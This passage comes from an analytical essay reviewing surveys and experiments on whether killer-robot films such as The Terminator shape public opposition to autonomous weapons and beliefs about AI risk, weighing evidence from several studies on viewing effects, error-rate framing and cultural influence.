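Randomly assigning fiction to people is the surest way to avoid the problem that they choose which films they watch. Bingaman and colleagues did this with pictures in the March 2020 survey. Some respondents saw the Skynet logo, a Terminator and Ultron, the villain of an *Avengers* film, while others saw virtual assistants, friendly-looking household robots or no picture. The pictures alone had no significant effect on support for AI, which fits Young and Carpenter's finding that a reminder of films has little effect on the public as a whole. The pictures made a small difference when combined with text. Support was lowest, at 2.22 out of 4, among people who saw the film villains with a sentence saying that AI might end humanity. It was highest, at 2.70, among those who saw the virtual assistants with a sentence about AI solving the world's problems.

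Jones and Paris (2018), in *It's the End of the World and They Know It*, exposed people to much more fiction. They ran three experiments on dystopian fiction, with 272 adults in the first and about 700 college-age people in the other two. Each experiment randomly assigned people to one of three groups. One group read the opening of *The Hunger Games*, in which a tyrannical government makes children fight to the death, and watched nearly 18 minutes of clips from the films, ending in armed revolt. A control group answered the questions without reading or watching anything. The third group got the dystopian *Divergent* in the first experiment, violent scenes from the *Fast and Furious* films in the second, and real news about violent protests in Thailand in the third.

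Everyone then used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how justified various actions against an unjust government are. Across the three experiments, *The Hunger Games* raised the average rating of armed rebellion from 20 to 27 and that of violent protest from 21 to 27. It didn't change the rating of civil disobedience, which was already above 70. *Divergent* had similar effects, but the *Fast and Furious* scenes produced no significant rise, so violent images alone don't seem to explain the result. In *Good Authority*, Jones and Paris describe the increases as seven to eight percentage points, but these are points on the slider, not the percentage of people who changed sides.

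The third experiment gave weaker results than the other two. The dystopian group rated violent protest and armed rebellion only 5 points higher than the control group did, and neither difference was significant, even though Jones and Paris used a lenient one-sided test. The dystopian group's rating of violent protest was significantly higher only when compared with that of the group that saw the Thai news. Pooled, the experiments are still good evidence that a story can shift moral judgments, at least for a few minutes. Although they concern rebellion rather than weapons, they make it hard to conclude that fiction has no influence just because a list of film titles had none.

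Jones and Paris also ran a test similar to Young and Carpenter's interaction, examining whether the story had a different effect on people who already knew it. In every group, those who had come across *The Hunger Games* before were about 8 points more willing to justify violence, much as Young and Carpenter's heavy viewers were more opposed to the weapons. The treatment appeared to move them 6 points more than it moved newcomers, but the standard error was also 6 points, so the true difference could be anywhere from about −6 to 18. Even with 550 people and much stronger exposure to fiction, Jones and Paris could not establish that people respond more to a story they already know.

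## Whether films explain public fear of autonomous weapons and AI

Young and Carpenter conclude that films explain little of the public's opposition to autonomous weapons. In Good Authority, they argue that science fiction fans are a small part of the population and that few people mention science fiction when explaining why they fear the weapons. They therefore attribute the opposition mainly to "legitimate fears over the weapons themselves".

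How much films could raise national opposition to the weapons depends on how many people are heavy viewers. Suppose, with invented figures, that 15 percent of Americans are heavy viewers and that 72 percent of them oppose the weapons, compared with 52 percent of everyone else. National opposition is then 0.15 × 72 + 0.85 × 52 = 55 percent, of which the heavy viewers' extra opposition accounts for 0.15 × 20 = 3 points. Even if films caused the whole 20-point gap, which the study can't show, most people would still be opposed without it. But if heavy viewers made up 40 percent of the public, the same gap would add 8 points, enough to raise opposition from 47 percent to 55 percent and make it the majority view.

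### The reasons people write down

Carpenter's 2013 survey asked people to explain their answers in their own words. Carpenter sorted 500 of the comments and reported in openDemocracy that opponents most often wrote that machines can't match human judgement of a situation. Many also stressed accountability, empathy or the possibility of machine error. When Carpenter presented the comments again in Good Authority the following year, three of the four most common labels for opponents' reasons were "humanity", "moral conscience" and "civilians". Some opponents worried about practical risks, such as terrorists hacking the weapons or a future tyrant turning them on Americans. Only "a very small number" wrote about a robot uprising. Supporters mostly wrote about protecting American troops.

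Concern about error was more prominent in a later survey. In June 2022, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka asked Americans to choose between a remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one for an air strike, and to explain their choice (*Algorithmic Aversion?*). Most of those who picked the piloted drone, without having read anything about error rates, wrote that a person would be less likely to hit the wrong target. Others objected on principle to a machine deciding to kill, or wrote that computers have no compassion. Few mentioned responsibility, which had come up often in 2013. The different question may explain this, since choosing between two drones over a village makes people think about who will be hit.

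These are mostly not the plots of killer robot films. Skynet, for example, sets out to exterminate everyone rather than mistaking a farmer for an insurgent. The comments are therefore evidence for Young and Carpenter's view, but people can only give reasons they can put into words, and a film might have affected someone who never thinks to mention it. Horowitz made a similar point about such comments in the 2016 exchange with Carpenter, arguing that moral attitudes are often unconscious and hard to articulate.

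Counting the respondents who mention films could miss some of the films' influence. In 2013, a respondent who had served in the military wrote that a machine has "no remorse, no compromise". In *The Terminator*, a soldier from the future warns that the machine can't be bargained with and feels no pity, remorse or fear. The respondent may not have had the film in mind, and anyone could arrive at the thought without it. But a researcher would probably classify the comment under moral conscience, so the count would leave it out even if the film had supplied the idea.

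### When everyone knows the Terminator

The arithmetic about heavy viewers has a more serious weakness, because it treats the opinions of light viewers as what everyone would think if the films did not exist. Light viewers also live in a country full of Terminator jokes and news stories illustrated with metal skulls. A simple way to write this is

opposition = u + s + c(viewing),

where *u* is the level of opposition in a world without such films, *s* is what the shared culture adds for everyone, and *c* is the extra opposition among heavy viewers. Comparing heavy with light viewers gives an estimate of *c*. It gives no information about *s*, because *s* is the same in both groups. In the invented example, 52 percent of light viewers oppose the weapons. Perhaps *u* is 52 and *s* is zero, or perhaps *u* is 30 and the films have added 22 points for everyone. The survey answers would be identical.

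The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose made this point about smoking in 1985. If everyone smoked twenty cigarettes a day, researchers who compared people with and without lung cancer would conclude that the disease was genetic, because smoking would not differ between them. ICDS quotes Scharre asking how people would see these weapons if James Cameron had never made the films, which is a question about *s*.

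People who have never seen the films are not a clean comparison group either. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 university students in Budapest about AI and robots. Only 15 of them liked science fiction, yet 50 brought it up without prompting. One said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Others knew the takeover story from friends or internet jokes.

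This seems to be the strongest objection to Young and Carpenter's conclusion. They have good grounds for saying that differences in viewing explain little of the national figure. But their claim that the opposition comes from the weapons themselves also requires *s* to be small, and their only evidence for that is the written comments. The objection doesn't show that *s* is large. Critics who blame the films for public opposition also need evidence, and the fact that everyone knows *The Terminator* doesn't provide it.

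### Military need and error rates

Another approach is to vary what people are told about the weapons and see whether their answers change. Experiments have found that facts about a particular weapon make a large difference, whereas they might be expected to make little difference if opposition were mostly a fear learned from films.

In Horowitz's 2016 experiment, opposition to autonomous weapons fell when people read that the weapons would protect American troops or work better than the alternatives. Among people who answered a version of Carpenter's question without that context, 48 percent opposed the weapons, 38 percent supported them and 15 percent were unsure, according to Carpenter in Duck of Minerva. Horowitz concluded that it was "too early" to say that autonomous weapons violate the public conscience, the standard in the Martens clause.

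Carpenter objected that leading questions can produce almost any answer, and that Horowitz had offered people only reasons to like the weapons. Carpenter said Horowitz "would have been the first to cry foul" if the survey had described robots slaughtering civilians or turning on their masters. Carpenter compared the experiment to asking people whether they would torture a prisoner to find a ticking bomb. Some say yes, but this hardly proves they think torture is right.

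Horowitz replied that his paper claimed only that opinion depends on context, and that some respondents had read that the weapons were *not* more effective. Carpenter had already shown that people opposed the weapons, he said, so he left out a version that described them as less effective. He added that Carpenter's own question was not neutral either, since someone who dislikes all weapons would also oppose autonomous ones. Carpenter answered in the comments that Horowitz had asked people to "turn their consciences off" during the survey.

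Carpenter has the better argument about conscience, because what people will accept to save their own troops is different from what they think is right. But Horowitz's method is more useful for finding out what causes an opinion, and Young and Carpenter used it themselves when they put film titles before the weapons questions.

Rosendorf and colleagues tested concern about error more directly. Their 999 respondents read about a United Nations force fighting the Islamist group Boko Haram in Nigeria. The force's commander wants to strike a suspected training camp in a village and can send either a remotely piloted drone or an autonomous one. The researchers randomly varied what respondents read about the risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents.

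With no information about risk, only 7 percent preferred the autonomous drone. Telling people that the two drones were equally likely to make this mistake roughly doubled the odds of choosing the autonomous one, which implies that roughly 13 percent chose it. When the piloted drone was modestly riskier, the odds rose about tenfold again, which implies about 60 percent. Making the autonomous drone much safer had no significant further effect, so a sizeable minority rejected it whatever the error rate. A sentence promising that officers would be held accountable made no significant difference.

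The 7 percent figure doesn't mean that the other 93 percent of Americans want a ban, because people had to choose one of the drones, and someone who would accept either could still prefer a human pilot. The large shift afterwards is more informative because it suggests that many people start out believing the machine will make more mistakes. A separate survey of 300 people found the same belief. On average, they put the risk of hitting the wrong target at about 55 percent for the autonomous drone and 37 percent for the piloted one. Horowitz and Maxey (2020) had similarly argued in *Morally Opposed?* that opposition to a new weapon may reflect doubts about whether it will work as much as moral qualms.

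Rosendorf and colleagues suggest that "robocalyptic" popular culture may add to people's distrust of autonomous machines. If so, films could affect opinion by making people expect the machines to make errors. The researchers did not measure film viewing, so they can't tell whether people learned to fear malfunction from films or from computers that crash. They do show that many people will drop their objection when they learn that the machine makes fewer mistakes, wherever they got the belief that it is prone to error.

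Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka later ran an experiment with Anja Dahlmann in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. The Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* summarised it in 2026. Information about the risk of error had similar effects in all four countries. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference, which helps to answer the worry that the Boko Haram scenario had made people unusually permissive. Support was higher in China than in the other three countries. Different films might be one reason, but so might different politics or a more favourable view of technology.

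### Killing without a human compared with other military AI

If people feared military machines in general, as a viewer of *The Terminator* might, they should dislike many uses of AI in war. For *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), the polling company Ipsos asked 1,000 people in each of nine countries how appropriate they found six such uses. The survey ran in January 2026 in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Taiwan, Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Finland.

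| Role of the AI | Without lethal force | With lethal force |
|---|---|---|
| Supports decisions | Finds enemy supply routes in satellite images | Identifies potential targets for future air strikes |
| Advises people during combat | Recommends safe evacuation routes | Suggests attack options |
| Acts by itself | Controls drones that disrupt enemy communications | Detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention |

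The last use was the least accepted in all nine countries, but its average rating fell below the seven-point scale's midpoint of 4 only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89. The question described a *defence* system, which may have made people more lenient. Support fell as the AI took over more of the decision. The final step, from advising people to acting alone, reduced support more when the AI could kill.

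Belief that AI benefits society was the best predictor of support across the six uses. Each extra point on the seven-point scale for this belief was associated with 0.45 points more support, compared with 0.17 for each extra point of hawkishness, or willingness to use military force. Principled opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions had almost no relationship with support for the six uses together (−0.01), but it did predict lower support for the fully autonomous lethal system. For that system, its coefficient on a common scale was −0.17, compared with 0.74 for belief in AI's benefits.

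Jungherr and colleagues found that people who saw more danger in AI, including a loss of control and a threat to humanity, were slightly *more* supportive of military AI, even of the fully autonomous lethal system. This result fits poorly with the idea that films frighten people about AI and that this fear then turns them against the weapons. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that such people may want their own country to have a powerful technology that its enemies will use anyway. Part of the link may also come from respondents who tend to choose high numbers whatever the statement. The survey questioned people only once and did not ask about films, so it can't settle the question, but it gives no sign that general fear of AI makes people reject autonomous killing.

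### From killer robots to AI risk

In a 2018 New York Times article about AI more broadly, Ed Finn argued that stories of rogue machines are a dangerous guide to the subject because they shape people's choices about how AI should work. Young and Carpenter replied in Good Authority that films about evil AI may influence fans "like Finn (and us!)" but have no measurable effect on the rest of the population.

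Their reply addresses a somewhat different claim from Finn's. They had measured public opinion of weapons, while Finn was concerned with decisions about AI, and a fairly small number of engineers and officials make most of those. If heavy viewers are more common among such people, an effect confined to fans could matter a great deal. ICDS says it is only a small exaggeration to call all security researchers science fiction fans, and quotes a head of the British air force who thought "a Terminator 2-type world" was "undoubtedly coming". A national average can't rule out that a film changed a decision by someone in this group, though remarks like these don't prove that one did.

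A legal version of Finn's argument concerns proposals to pause the development of advanced AI or require its developers to get a licence. On this view, decades of films about murderous computers have taught audiences to see AI negatively, and lawmakers should correct for that distortion before they act, especially since a pause might be hard to lift. The argument needs evidence for three claims. First, films would have to make people more worried about AI, but Brewer and colleagues found no overall relationship between science fiction viewing and support for AI. Second, that worry would have to motivate the people who propose pauses, many of whom give technical reasons. Third, the worry would have to be exaggerated, which no study of film audiences can show.

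Vicsek and Pinter's interviews suggest that fiction affects what people can picture more than what they believe. Vicsek and Pinter asked the students to imagine a very bad future with AI and a very good one, regardless of how likely either was, and separately asked what they expected to happen. The students described bad futures easily and in detail, often using a film as shorthand ("Like the Matrix!"). Their good futures were mostly vague, or were today's life with better robot vacuum cleaners. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference an "imagination gap". Yet most students did not expect the bad futures to happen as films show them. They typically thought the stories exaggerated a real problem, and placed the worst outcomes 100 to 200 years away. A few had reacted against the films' gloom and become more positive about AI.

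This may explain why films came up so often in Budapest and so seldom in the American comments. Films offer plenty of scenes for describing a terrible future, but they are less useful for explaining why someone opposes a weapon. The comparison is only suggestive, because the students were few and young, and talked for half an hour or more.

Recent experiments on beliefs about AI risk have mostly used words rather than films. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median estimate of existential risk from AI developed without restraint rose from 50 to 70 percent among people who attended a talk and discussion at Harvard. Estimates changed more among those who knew less about the subject beforehand. An audience with such a high initial estimate is hardly typical, but the result suggests that arguments can shift these beliefs in an evening. *Does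 Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) describes a design in which participants answer questions, read a packet of articles, and then answer again. One group's packet is a "Doomsday" collection about severe risks. Replacing the packet with a film would test Finn's claim more directly than a list of titles can.

Vicsek and Pinter also worry that dramatic dangers draw attention away from present ones such as job losses and biased algorithms. The experiments in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* randomly assigned people to read headlines about different risks and found no such distraction. A headline is a much weaker stimulus than a film, so this result only partly addresses their worry.

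### Where a fear comes from and whether it is justified

A fear that came entirely from films could still be correct. Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies* treats the films as a good way to tell a broad audience about a danger that most people will never read a book about. It also quotes a BBC article comparing them to *Jaws*, which made people more afraid of sharks than the science warrants. The comparison works because scientists have counted shark attacks and can show that the fear is exaggerated. The popularity of *Jaws* shows only where the fear may have come from.

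The origin of a fear matters when someone uses its popularity as evidence. If Americans would have feared autonomous weapons after seeing *The Terminator* whether or not the weapons were dangerous, a poll showing that they are afraid is weak evidence of danger. The fear's origin doesn't make the arguments about civilians and accountability any stronger or weaker. Military tests could check some of the fears, such as whether an autonomous drone hits the wrong people more often than a piloted one, but no error rate could refute the view that only a person should decide to kill.

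Young and Carpenter's findings apply only partly to AI risk. Their respondents judged a machine built to kill, while people who think about AI in general also weigh its benefits. In Jungherr and colleagues' survey, the benefits people saw in AI were the best predictor of support, even for military uses. The films also depict something closer to an AI takeover than to a drone misidentifying a civilian, so they could influence views of AI risk more than they influenced views of weapons. Young and Carpenter's respondents were all Americans, surveyed before chatbots were part of everyday life. The students whom Vicsek and Pinter interviewed in Budapest in 2024 and 2025 relied less on science fiction than those interviewed three years earlier, because many had used ChatGPT and could talk about that instead.
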